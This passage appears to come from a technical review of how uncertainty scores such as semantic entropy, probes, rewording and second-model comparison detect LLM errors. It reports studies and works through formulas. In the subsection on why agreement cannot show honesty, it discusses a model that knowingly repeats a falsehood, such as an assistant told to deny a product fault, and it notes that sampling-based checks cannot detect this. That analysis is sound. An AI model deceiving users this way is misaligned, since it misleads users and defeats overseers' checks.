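Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine post-trained models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

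This changes the mix of errors. Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and makes 30 scattered and 10 self-consistent errors, while a larger one answers 82 correctly and makes 8 scattered and 10 self-consistent errors. The self-consistent share of the errors rises from 25% to 56%. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.87 on scattered errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC falls from 0.77 for the small model to 0.64 for the larger one. The larger model's unanimous answers can still be more reliable, because more of its answers are right.

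All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not continue. But the law school test described earlier suggests that the leading models of 2025 still had the problem.

Self-consistent errors also occur outside trivia. In *When Stability Fails*, three models had to pick out the genes that met a statistical threshold. They returned nearly identical lists on every run, but some of these lists shared no genes with the reference list from a standard statistics program. In some cases the model returned an empty list every time.

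*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern in medicine. It measured how consistently models applied a concept across related prompts, rather than across repeats of one prompt. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. The result is based on 440 pairs of model and concept and is only moderately strong ($p=0.036$ after allowing for similarities within models and within concepts). Within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts the mistakes involved. Some models may be more consistent than others regardless of their medical knowledge.

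### How well different scores detect them

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of score on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model. For each model and question set, they built two test sets, one where the wrong answers were all scattered errors and one where they were all self-consistent. One of the scores came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

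| Score | Scattered errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow largely from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected wrong answers whose samples all had the same meaning, which is the same as selecting those with a semantic entropy of zero. No right answer can have a lower entropy than that. If a share $u$ of the right answers also have zero entropy, those pairs are ties, the remaining right answers rank below the errors, and

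$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}u+0\cdot(1-u)=\tfrac{u}{2}$$

The formula gives an AUROC of 0.4 when $u=0.8$, and at most 0.5 for any model. The measured values can differ slightly from the formula because the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten samples rather than 15. The range of 0.36 to 0.54 therefore adds little information beyond the definition, and the frequency of self-consistent errors is more informative.

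The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative than the result for semantic entropy, because the researchers did not use P(True) or probe scores to select the errors. Both methods did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors are harder to tell from right answers even with access to the model's internal state. But the probes stayed well above chance, so the internal state contained some information that the samples did not.

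### Where they come from

Tan and colleagues did not test what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest that the errors may come from misconceptions that are common in the training data or from biases from later training. Another possibility is that the model confuses two similar people, places or things.

The evidence is best for misconceptions, which a model trained to predict text learns along with the facts. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of 0.58. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Wrong answers were therefore more varied, but not by enough to separate the two groups. Probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92 in the same comparison, and between 0.80 and 0.97 in the main results for 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

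A second test helps to show that the misconceptions are responsible, not a general weakness in the scores. Cho and colleagues used P(True) on four question sets with Qwen2 7B, keeping the same prompt template throughout. They compared it with a simple probe that checks whether the activations for an answer are closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones.

| Question set | P(True) | Probe |
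|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

P(True) was about as good as the probe on ordinary questions and no better than chance on misconceptions. (Another table in the paper gives P(True) a score of 0.64 on TruthfulQA for the same model, which is still low.)

The probes had important advantages over semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues trained them on answers already marked right or wrong, which semantic entropy does not need. The two methods also did slightly different tasks, since the probes judged answers supplied by the question set, while semantic entropy measures the spread of answers that the model writes itself. But a probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 across the other three sets. Training on several sets at once raised this to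 between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five post-trained models in that test. A user without labelled questions of the right kind cannot expect to match the figures in the table.

There is less evidence that confusing similar things leads a model to give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose two bridges have similar names, and far more has been written about one of them, which opened in 1932. Asked when the other opened, a model may give 1932 nearly all the probability and so repeat it in every sample, just as it would if it knew the answer. The model in the earlier cancer-drug example also confused two similar names, but it alternated between them, so semantic entropy could detect the mistake. How often models make such confusions consistently is an open question. When they do, rewording the question while keeping the bridge's name would not expose the mistake, but adding the bridge's location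 might.

Post-training can turn a scattered error into a self-consistent one, because a reward for correct answers favours always giving the most likely answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) compared the first-token probabilities of wrong answers from base models and from versions trained to follow instructions. About 20% of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and of at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Llama and Gemma models showed similar differences. This supports the idea that post-training makes models more certain of their errors, but first-token probability is only an indirect measure of whether all the samples would agree. Tan and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results cannot show how many of the self-consistent errors were already present in the base models.

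### Whether rewording exposes them

A self-consistent error may depend on the exact wording of the question. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is 3691 a prime number?" GPT-3.5 answered no, claiming once that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13 and once that it is divisible by 7 and 19. Both claims are false, since 3691 is prime. When the question was reworded as "Is the number 3691 prime?", the model answered yes.

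The researchers tested this on 500 questions about prime numbers, where the right answer was always yes, and 500 about whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college, where the right answer was always no. They paired each question with a wrong answer, then compared that answer with either ten sampled answers to the original wording or one answer to each of ten rewordings. If most of the new answers disagreed with it, the method flagged it as wrong. Repeated sampling flagged 48% of the wrong answers about primes and 30% of those about senators, while rewording flagged 93% and 97%.

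Because these are yes-or-no questions, a model that disagrees with a wrong answer has normally given the right one. The results therefore also show how often each model mostly gave the wrong answer:

| Model | Primes, original wording | Primes, reworded | Senators, original wording | Senators, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 7% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 9% | 82% | 38% |
| PaLM 2 | 73% | 10% | 81% | 34% |

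Of the questions about primes that a model mostly got wrong, at most about one in seven were still mostly answered wrong after rewording. For questions about senators, that share was at most 4% for GPT-3.5 and at most 47% for GPT-4.

These results probably make rewording look better than it is. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to say yes to reworded questions about primes would have exposed every error without checking whether any number was prime. Both kinds of question also came from earlier research on hallucination, and their original wording seems to have been especially likely to cause errors. On open-ended questions, where the researchers marked GPT-3.5's own answers by hand, rewording raised AUROC much less, from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on real search queries. All three models date from 2023 or earlier.

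More recent results suggest that many errors persist when questions are reworded. Faghih and colleagues took the questions that each model failed to answer correctly in their original wording and checked whether it answered any of the rewordings correctly. GPT-4.1 did so for 45% of these questions on TruthfulQA but only 20% on SimpleQA. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 32B did so for 38% on TruthfulQA and 5% on SimpleQA.

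On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's answers received more than one grade across the wordings for 54% of the questions it missed, so it can have given the same wrong answer to every wording for at most 46% of them. The true share is probably lower, because two different wrong answers get the same grade and some of the misses were refusals. But questions were counted as missed based on a single greedy answer, so they include many scattered errors, which are easier to expose. Among self-consistent errors, the share that survives rewording could be higher than 46%.

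Faghih and colleagues also had the model write several rewordings of a question and then answer with all of them in view. On SimpleQA, this raised accuracy slightly for six of seven models, but it mainly replaced refusals with wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39% to 42%, and its wrong answers stayed at 50%. Comparing separate answers to each wording avoids this problem, because a user can treat disagreement as a reason to reject the answer.

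In the multiple-choice tests by Lunardi and colleagues, too, many errors may have persisted across paraphrases, since most answers stayed the same across all six wordings, whether or not they were right. If a model gives the same answer to every wording of 80% of questions but gets only 60% of the original wordings right, it must give the same wrong answer to every wording of at least 20% of questions.

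Simhi and colleagues studied a special case, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can answer the question correctly. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly in a greedy answer and in five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They then put each question after an introduction in which either a child asks for help with a school project or, in text with deliberate spelling mistakes, a student named Bob tries to pass a test. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right from wrong, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probabilities or by semantic entropy. In tests of ways to flag the wrong answers, a score based on the variety of sampled answers missed more of them than scores based on token probabilities did.

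Changing the prompt exposes all of these errors by definition, because only questions that the model answered correctly under the first prompt were included. The overlap between the two introductions is more useful. Questions with a high-certainty error under both introductions made up between 7% and 36% of those with one under at least one introduction, depending on the model, question set and measure of certainty. For random selections of wrong answers, the overlap was between 2% and 13%. If both introductions produced the same number of high-certainty errors, the 7% to 36% range would mean that between 13% and 53% of the errors under one also appeared under the other.

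These are changes of context, not paraphrases, and an overlap means only that both answers were wrong with high certainty, though they may have differed. The selection also excludes questions to which the model has learned a false answer, and rewording is least likely to expose those errors. None of these studies takes the errors that a model makes in every sample and counts how many persist across a checked set of paraphrases. The closest result is from Taparia and colleagues, who found a 17% error rate for answers that varied little across both samples and paraphrases.

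### Asking a second model

Comparing different models' answers can expose self-consistent errors if the models do not share them. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Comparing the two models would therefore expose most of these errors, though it would not show which model was right. It would also raise false alarms whenever Qwen was right and Llama was wrong.

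The researchers used the second model in a different way. They gave it the first model's question and answer, read its internal activations, and trained a probe on them. The final score combines this probe's score $s_V$ with the score $s_M$ from a probe of the first model:

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,s_M+\lambda\,s_V$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate questions with known answers. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a probe of the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding one of Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight was 1, so the combined score depended only on the second model. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but the user must have labelled examples and access to both models' activations, which rules out most commercial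 models.

Comparing only the text of the answers works on black-box models, but the second model has to know enough about the subject. In the *SAC3* tests, Zhang and colleagues also put the original and reworded questions to Guanaco, an open model with 33 billion parameters. Comparing against its answers caught 94% of the wrong answers about primes but only 46% of those about senators, because Guanaco often declined to answer. Adding its answers to GPT-3.5's raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.87 on HotpotQA but did not change it on search queries.

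*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares the two approaches fairly by using the same number of answers for each. It takes one answer from each of $M$ models and $M$ samples from a single model, then compares the most common answer in each set. According to its theory, the deciding factor is whether the models' errors are independent of one another.

Different models' errors are often strongly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly.

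| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers estimated that, on Helm, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong. A second model that is accurate enough to be useful is therefore also more likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

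The 60% in this study and the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly. If the second model is wrong on 30% of the first model's self-consistent errors, chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeats it in every sample half the time, the two models would share $0.3\times0.6\times0.5=9\%$ of the errors. Question format also affects how often models agree on a wrong answer, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few. The 9.6% also comes from only one pair of models, and the second was five times the size of the first.

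*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from consulting sources, not from consensus.

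That conclusion is about choosing an answer, and disagreement could still be useful as a warning. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the vote was wrong on 15.7%, so at least one model was right in about nine out of ten of the cases where the vote was wrong. A user who accepted only unanimous answers would have avoided all of those errors. That user would also have rejected correct majority answers whenever any model disagreed, which could happen often with 15 models of varying quality.

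### Why agreement cannot show honesty

A model may also repeat a false answer because its developers trained it to, because its instructions require it, or because it is deceiving the user. Samples alone cannot distinguish these cases from an ordinary mistake. Suppose two models have the same answer probabilities for every prompt, but one has learned a false date for the bridge, while the other has learned the true date and also learned to state the false one. Any score calculated from their answers, including agreement rate and semantic entropy, would have the same distribution for both models, so neither more samples nor rewording the question would tell them apart.

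This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it does not depend on how often models deceive people. Conversely, an honest model that does not know the date may give a different year each time, and its agreement rate would then be lower than the deceptive model's.

Simhi and colleagues found that models that could answer a question correctly gave a wrong answer with high certainty when the introduction to the prompt changed. This shows that a model can consistently give a false answer even when it has learned the true one, though nothing in the experiment suggests an intention to deceive.

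Internal activations could in principle distinguish the two imaginary models, since only their answers are identical. Cho and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. Shifting Qwen2 7B's activations one way along this direction lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 61%. Shifting them in random directions had almost no effect.

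A probe for correctness predicts whether an answer is right, so it can't test for honesty. Ideally, it would give the same low score to a mistake and a lie. It can also fail badly on unfamiliar material. Probes trained on TruthfulQA tended to rate wrong answers above right ones on HaluEval, a set of questions, passages and answers in a different format, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47.

A second model can expose a deliberate falsehood if that model has no reason to repeat it. For example, if a company instructs its assistant to deny a product fault, a model without that instruction may describe the fault. The user would learn that the answers conflict, but would need other evidence to find out which is true and whether the false one was a mistake.

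## Varied answers that are not errors

Disagreement can mislead too, because a model may give varied answers about something it knows well. Two of the reasons came up earlier: the question may be ambiguous, as with President Roosevelt's wife, or the user may want variety, as with a request for a joke. A clear question can also have several correct answers. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, a model can correctly answer acetaminophen in one sample and ibuprofen in the next. Asking what the user means would settle which President Roosevelt they have in mind, but it wouldn't reduce the number of drugs that treat headaches. (The nested answers that Dong and colleagues studied are another source of harmless disagreement.)

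### Questions with several correct answers

The headache example comes from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with a question about the active ingredient in Tylenol. The paper supposes that 18 of 20 samples are correct for each question. All 18 correct answers about Tylenol are acetaminophen, so that question's agreement rate is 0.9. For the headache drug, six samples give acetaminophen and 12 give ibuprofen, so the agreement rate for acetaminophen is only 0.3, although the model is just as accurate.

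To measure this effect, the researchers built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers but keeps the type of knowledge the same. The table gives average percentages for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
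|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Average agreement was within about 3 points of accuracy on questions with one correct answer, but 26 points below accuracy on questions with six. P(True) and stated confidence fell much less as the number of correct answers increased, though both were too high throughout.

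The problem was worse for the larger of two Llama models. As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, confidence estimated from agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that the larger model knows more of the correct answers and so alternates among more of them. Mixing questions with different numbers of correct answers also lowered AUROC for most of the 15 methods they tested.

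One method adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the most probable one. In the paper that proposed it, this method gave the best calibration on mixed questions. But a high total does not show that all the answers are correct. If a model is asked when a bridge opened and gives 1932 and 1934 a probability of 0.5 each, the total is 1, even though at most one of those years can be correct.

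### Checking whether each answer is acceptable

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, propose judging each sampled answer separately instead of comparing the answers with one another. A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each answer is adequate, meaning that it fits at least one plausible reading of the question. The score, called PROBAR, is the share of $N$ samples that pass:

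$$\text{PROBAR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,y_n \text{ is adequate}\,]$$

The table, adapted from one of their examples, shows how this differs from semantic entropy when three models each answer the ambiguous question "What is a date?" ten times.

| Answers | Semantic entropy | PROBAR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a fruit, 3 a calendar day, 3 a romantic meeting | 1.09 | 1.0 |
| 4 a fruit, 3 a bird, 3 a unit of weight | 1.09 | 0.4 |
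| 10 a bird | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy gives the first two models the same score and ranks the third as the most certain, although all of its answers are wrong.

Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on four sizes of Meta's OPT model, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten samples per prompt and used language models as judges, without showing them the reference answers. On 246 questions about a passage, half of them ambiguous, PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, ordinary entropy and a version of P(True), apart from one near tie. It also led on the unambiguous questions, which they attribute to its ability to detect confident errors.

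Semantic entropy did worse than PROBAR with an automatic judge even when the researchers grouped the answers to 50 ambiguous questions by hand, so grouping mistakes do not explain the difference. On 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which come without a passage, PROBAR led for three of the four model sizes. The OPT models' answers to these questions differed mostly in wording, so valid differences in meaning inflated semantic entropy less.

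As a simple substitute for open requests, the researchers had the models predict the next word of a passage. People had supplied about 40 acceptable continuations for each of 100 passages. To create errors, the researchers also swapped in unrelated passages for the right ones. PROBAR did best here too, but the test favours it. A model should vary its words about as much after reading the wrong passage as after reading the right one, so entropy is unlikely to detect the swap.

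The way they scaled entropy may also have weakened it. They divided each value by the highest entropy possible for the number of clusters found. A five–five split between two answers scores the same as ten different answers, because both reach the maximum for their number of clusters.

PROBAR also depends heavily on the judge. For the questions about a passage, the judge was a 2024 model from Mistral, newer than the OPT models, so part of PROBAR's advantage may come from the judge's greater ability. For AmbigQA, the judge had to rely on what it had learned in training, and the researchers did not check its verdicts by hand. An adequate answer can also be useless to the person asking, as when someone who wants to know about calendar dates gets a correct description of the fruit.

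### Clarifying the question

The clarifications used by Hou and colleagues are part of a method called input clarification ensembling, which has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification says that the country is the US.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
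3. The program splits the entropy into a part within versions and a part between them, as described earlier for paraphrases.

The entropy between clarified versions of a question measures ambiguity. For example, one AmbigQA question asks for the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) explain in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that the answer is mafic rock for the oceanic crust and granite for the continental crust. If a model always answers each clarified version correctly, the entropy within versions is zero and the entropy between them is 0.69. The model knows both facts, and the user needs to say which crust they mean.

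Suppose instead that one paraphrase of the bridge question always produces 1932 and another always produces 1934. The entropies are again zero and 0.69, but the bridge has only one opening year, so the model must be wrong for at least one wording. The same entropies mean something different here because paraphrases ask for the same information, while the clarifications ask for different information. The paraphrase filters described earlier should therefore reject every useful clarification. If the paraphrases drift in meaning, it is harder to tell whether varied answers come from errors or from different questions.

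Hou and colleagues detect ambiguity by writing clarifications of a question and measuring the entropy between versions. They detect mistakes by writing rewordings and measuring the total entropy. On 200 real search queries, total entropy detected GPT-3.5's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy. On 200 grade-school maths problems, the AUROCs were 0.897 and 0.882.

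They tested ambiguity detection on 200 AmbigQA questions and AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous and clear instructions that they created. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Entropy between clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Entropy between clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

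The difference between the last two rows shows how much the results depend on finding the right clarifications. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, and the score can't reflect a reading that the clarifying model misses. The score also fails if the model under test can't answer the clarified questions correctly. For instance, a model that answers "granite" for both kinds of crust gets an ambiguity score of zero. Conversely, unambiguous AmbigQA questions still averaged 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Unnecessary clarifications could cause this, as could noise from drawing only ten samples per version.

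An advantage of this method is that a system can then show the clarifications to the user and ask which one they meant.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

When a clear question has several correct answers, clarifying it won't remove the variety. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for such questions in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. The method adds an earlier answer to the prompt and measures how much the next answer depends on it. In the version tested in *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), the prompt begins with a statement that a particular answer is possible, then repeats the question. If the model has learned that both ibuprofen and acetaminophen treat headaches, mentioning ibuprofen should have little effect on its next answer. If it hasn't, it may use the mention as evidence and shift towards ibuprofen.

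Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, explain with a coin why this could reveal a lack of knowledge. A model may give heads a probability of 0.5 because it knows that the coin is fair, or because it can't tell which way the coin is biased. In the first case, seeing one toss tells the model nothing about the next. In the second, suppose the coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. After one head, the probability of another is

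$$\frac{0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2}{0.5}=0.82$$

The rise from 0.5 to 0.82 also shows how far the first prediction was likely to be from the truth. Johnson and colleagues multiply the original probability of an answer by the rise in its probability after the model sees that answer:

$$V(y)=p(y)\,\bigl[p(y\mid y\text{ shown})-p(y)\bigr]=0.5\times0.32=0.16$$

This equals $0.4^2$, the squared distance between the prediction of 0.5 and the coin's true probability, whether the coin favours heads or tails.

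The guarantee requires a model that makes calibrated predictions about pairs of true answers. The model is trained on two independent true answers to each question, and is given the first answer when it predicts the second. Ordinary language models are not trained this way, so they may copy a suggested answer for other reasons.

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions, some with answers that the model could in principle learn and some with random answers. The first digit of each question showed which type it was. After training, putting an answer in the prompt made that answer more likely for the learnable questions, even when it was wrong, but had no effect for the random ones. This shows that a model trained to predict text can learn to treat the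 two types differently in a simple setting. Real questions have no digit marking their type, so the experiment does not show that a large model can tell the two apart.

Iterative prompting combines the changes in probability into one score, the mutual information between the first and second answers. Let $q_1(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ to the original prompt, $q(b\mid a)$ the probability of $b$ after the model sees $a$, and $q_2(b)$ the average probability of $b$ over the answers shown. Then

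$$I=\sum_{a,b}q_1(a)\,q(b\mid a)\log\frac{q(b\mid a)}{q_2(b)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question with each of two drugs half the time. If its second answer is independent of its first, $I$ is zero. If the second answer matches the first 90% of the time, $I$ is 0.37, and if it always matches, $I$ is 0.69.

### What the bound guarantees

Ilia and Aziz describe the result of Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues as a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. A standard identity shows how such a bound can arise. Let $Q$ be the model's distribution over pairs of answers and $P$ the true distribution for one answer. Assume that true answers are independent, so that seeing one does not change the chances of the next. The distance between the model's pairs and the true pairs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), is

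$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P\times P)=I+\mathrm{KL}(q_1\,\|\,P)+\mathrm{KL}(q_2\,\|\,P)$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the distance is at least $I$. If $I$ is high, the model's pairs of answers cannot match the true distribution.

A low $I$ does not guarantee that the model is right. If a model answers 1932 whatever the prompt suggests, $I$ is zero even if the bridge opened in 1934, because the whole error is in the other two terms. Iterative prompting therefore misses an error that the model repeats both across samples and after seeing other answers.

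A high $I$ does not prove that the first answer was unreliable either. Suppose both drugs are equally common in the true distribution and the model gives each of them half the time, so its first answers match that distribution exactly. If, 90% of the time, the model repeats whichever drug the prompt mentions, $I$ is still 0.37, because the bound also counts how the model responds to suggestions. Tomov and colleagues call the method's assumptions about model behaviour unrealistic, citing research on what models do when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. In practice, $I$ must also be estimated from a limited number of answers, which adds error.

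### Why entropy fails when several answers are true

Tomov and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation of why entropy detects errors on ordinary question sets but not on ambiguous ones. They treat the truth as a distribution $p^*$ over answers and the model's answers as a distribution $p$. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

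If only one answer is true, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic part is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true answer. High entropy must then mean high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if the model gives no answer a probability above 0.4, the epistemic part is at least $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the model may be confident and wrong. But the average epistemic part limits how often this can happen. If the leading answer has a probability of at least 0.95 and is wrong, the epistemic part is at least $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0. If the epistemic part averages 0.3 over all questions, at most 10% of questions can have an error of this size. If the model is this confident on 60% of questions, at most a sixth of its confident answers are wrong. The guarantee weakens on harder questions, where the average is higher.

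Both arguments fail when several answers can be true. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If the true distribution is also half and half, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero. If only one answer is true, it is 0.69. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score calculated from it alone can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of possible answers. The result applies to the agreement rate and to semantic entropy, and drawing more samples does not help. PROBAR, clarification and iterative prompting fall outside the proof because they use other information, but that doesn't show that they work.

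To test the theory, the researchers needed questions with known answer distributions, which they estimated by counting the English Wikipedia passages that support each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

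The next table shows how well each score ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, measured as the probability that the score ranks two questions correctly. Random ranking would give 0.5. Each range covers base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, except for the ensemble, which combines all three families.

| Score | TriviaQA (one true answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
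|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Non-linear probe of internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every score did much worse on questions with several true answers, even iterative prompting, which was designed for such questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores got the ranking backwards, because high entropy often meant that the model had captured the variety of true answers.

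Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of questions. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. The researchers suggest that varied answers often come from a lack of knowledge in a small model but more often reflect real variety among correct answers in a larger one. Wang and colleagues similarly found that agreement fell more for the larger Llama model on MACE.

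The test measures distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, so these results do not show that entropy is useless for detecting wrong answers to ambiguous questions. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but the researchers' method, which gives missing answers a probability of 0.01, assigns it an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.87. This distinction matters for post-trained models because their entropy fell to zero on most questions, even those with several true answers.

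### Predicting errors on ambiguous questions

Staliūnaitė and colleagues counted an answer as an error only if it matched none of the accepted answers. They trained a separate small network to predict errors from each uncertainty score. They then added information about whether each question was ambiguous, taken from either the dataset's labels or a second network's prediction. They measured the results by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a user discards answers at random and 1 if the user discards all the wrong answers first. The table shows results for Qwen3 14B, with separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions.

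| Question set and score | Score alone | With ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Semantic entropy was weaker on AmbigQA than on TriviaQA, but it still predicted errors. Iterative prompting did poorly on both datasets, although Tomov and colleagues found it nearly as good as semantic entropy on TriviaQA. The two studies used different models and measures, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

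Information about ambiguity usually helped, but predicted ambiguity helped more than the labels. The researchers suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. For iterative prompting on TriviaQA, however, the labels did not help, while the predictions raised the result from 0.20 to 0.57. The ambiguity predictor uses uncertainty scores as its input, so it may also have picked up information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. Mistakes in the TriviaQA labels, which a language model wrote, are another possible cause. The researchers also chose their settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they report results, so the results may be better than they would be on new questions.

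## Measuring uncertainty about values, where no answer key exists

Researchers also use repeated sampling and rewording to study what a model prefers or judges to be right. A model asked whether to help a dying parent end their life may choose the same action in every sample, but no answer key can show whether that choice is correct. Researchers therefore cannot compute AUROC or calibration error, so they measure stability instead, which is how consistently the model makes the same choice across samples, wordings and orders of the options. Here, "prefers" means only that the model tends to choose an option.

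### A survey of moral dilemmas

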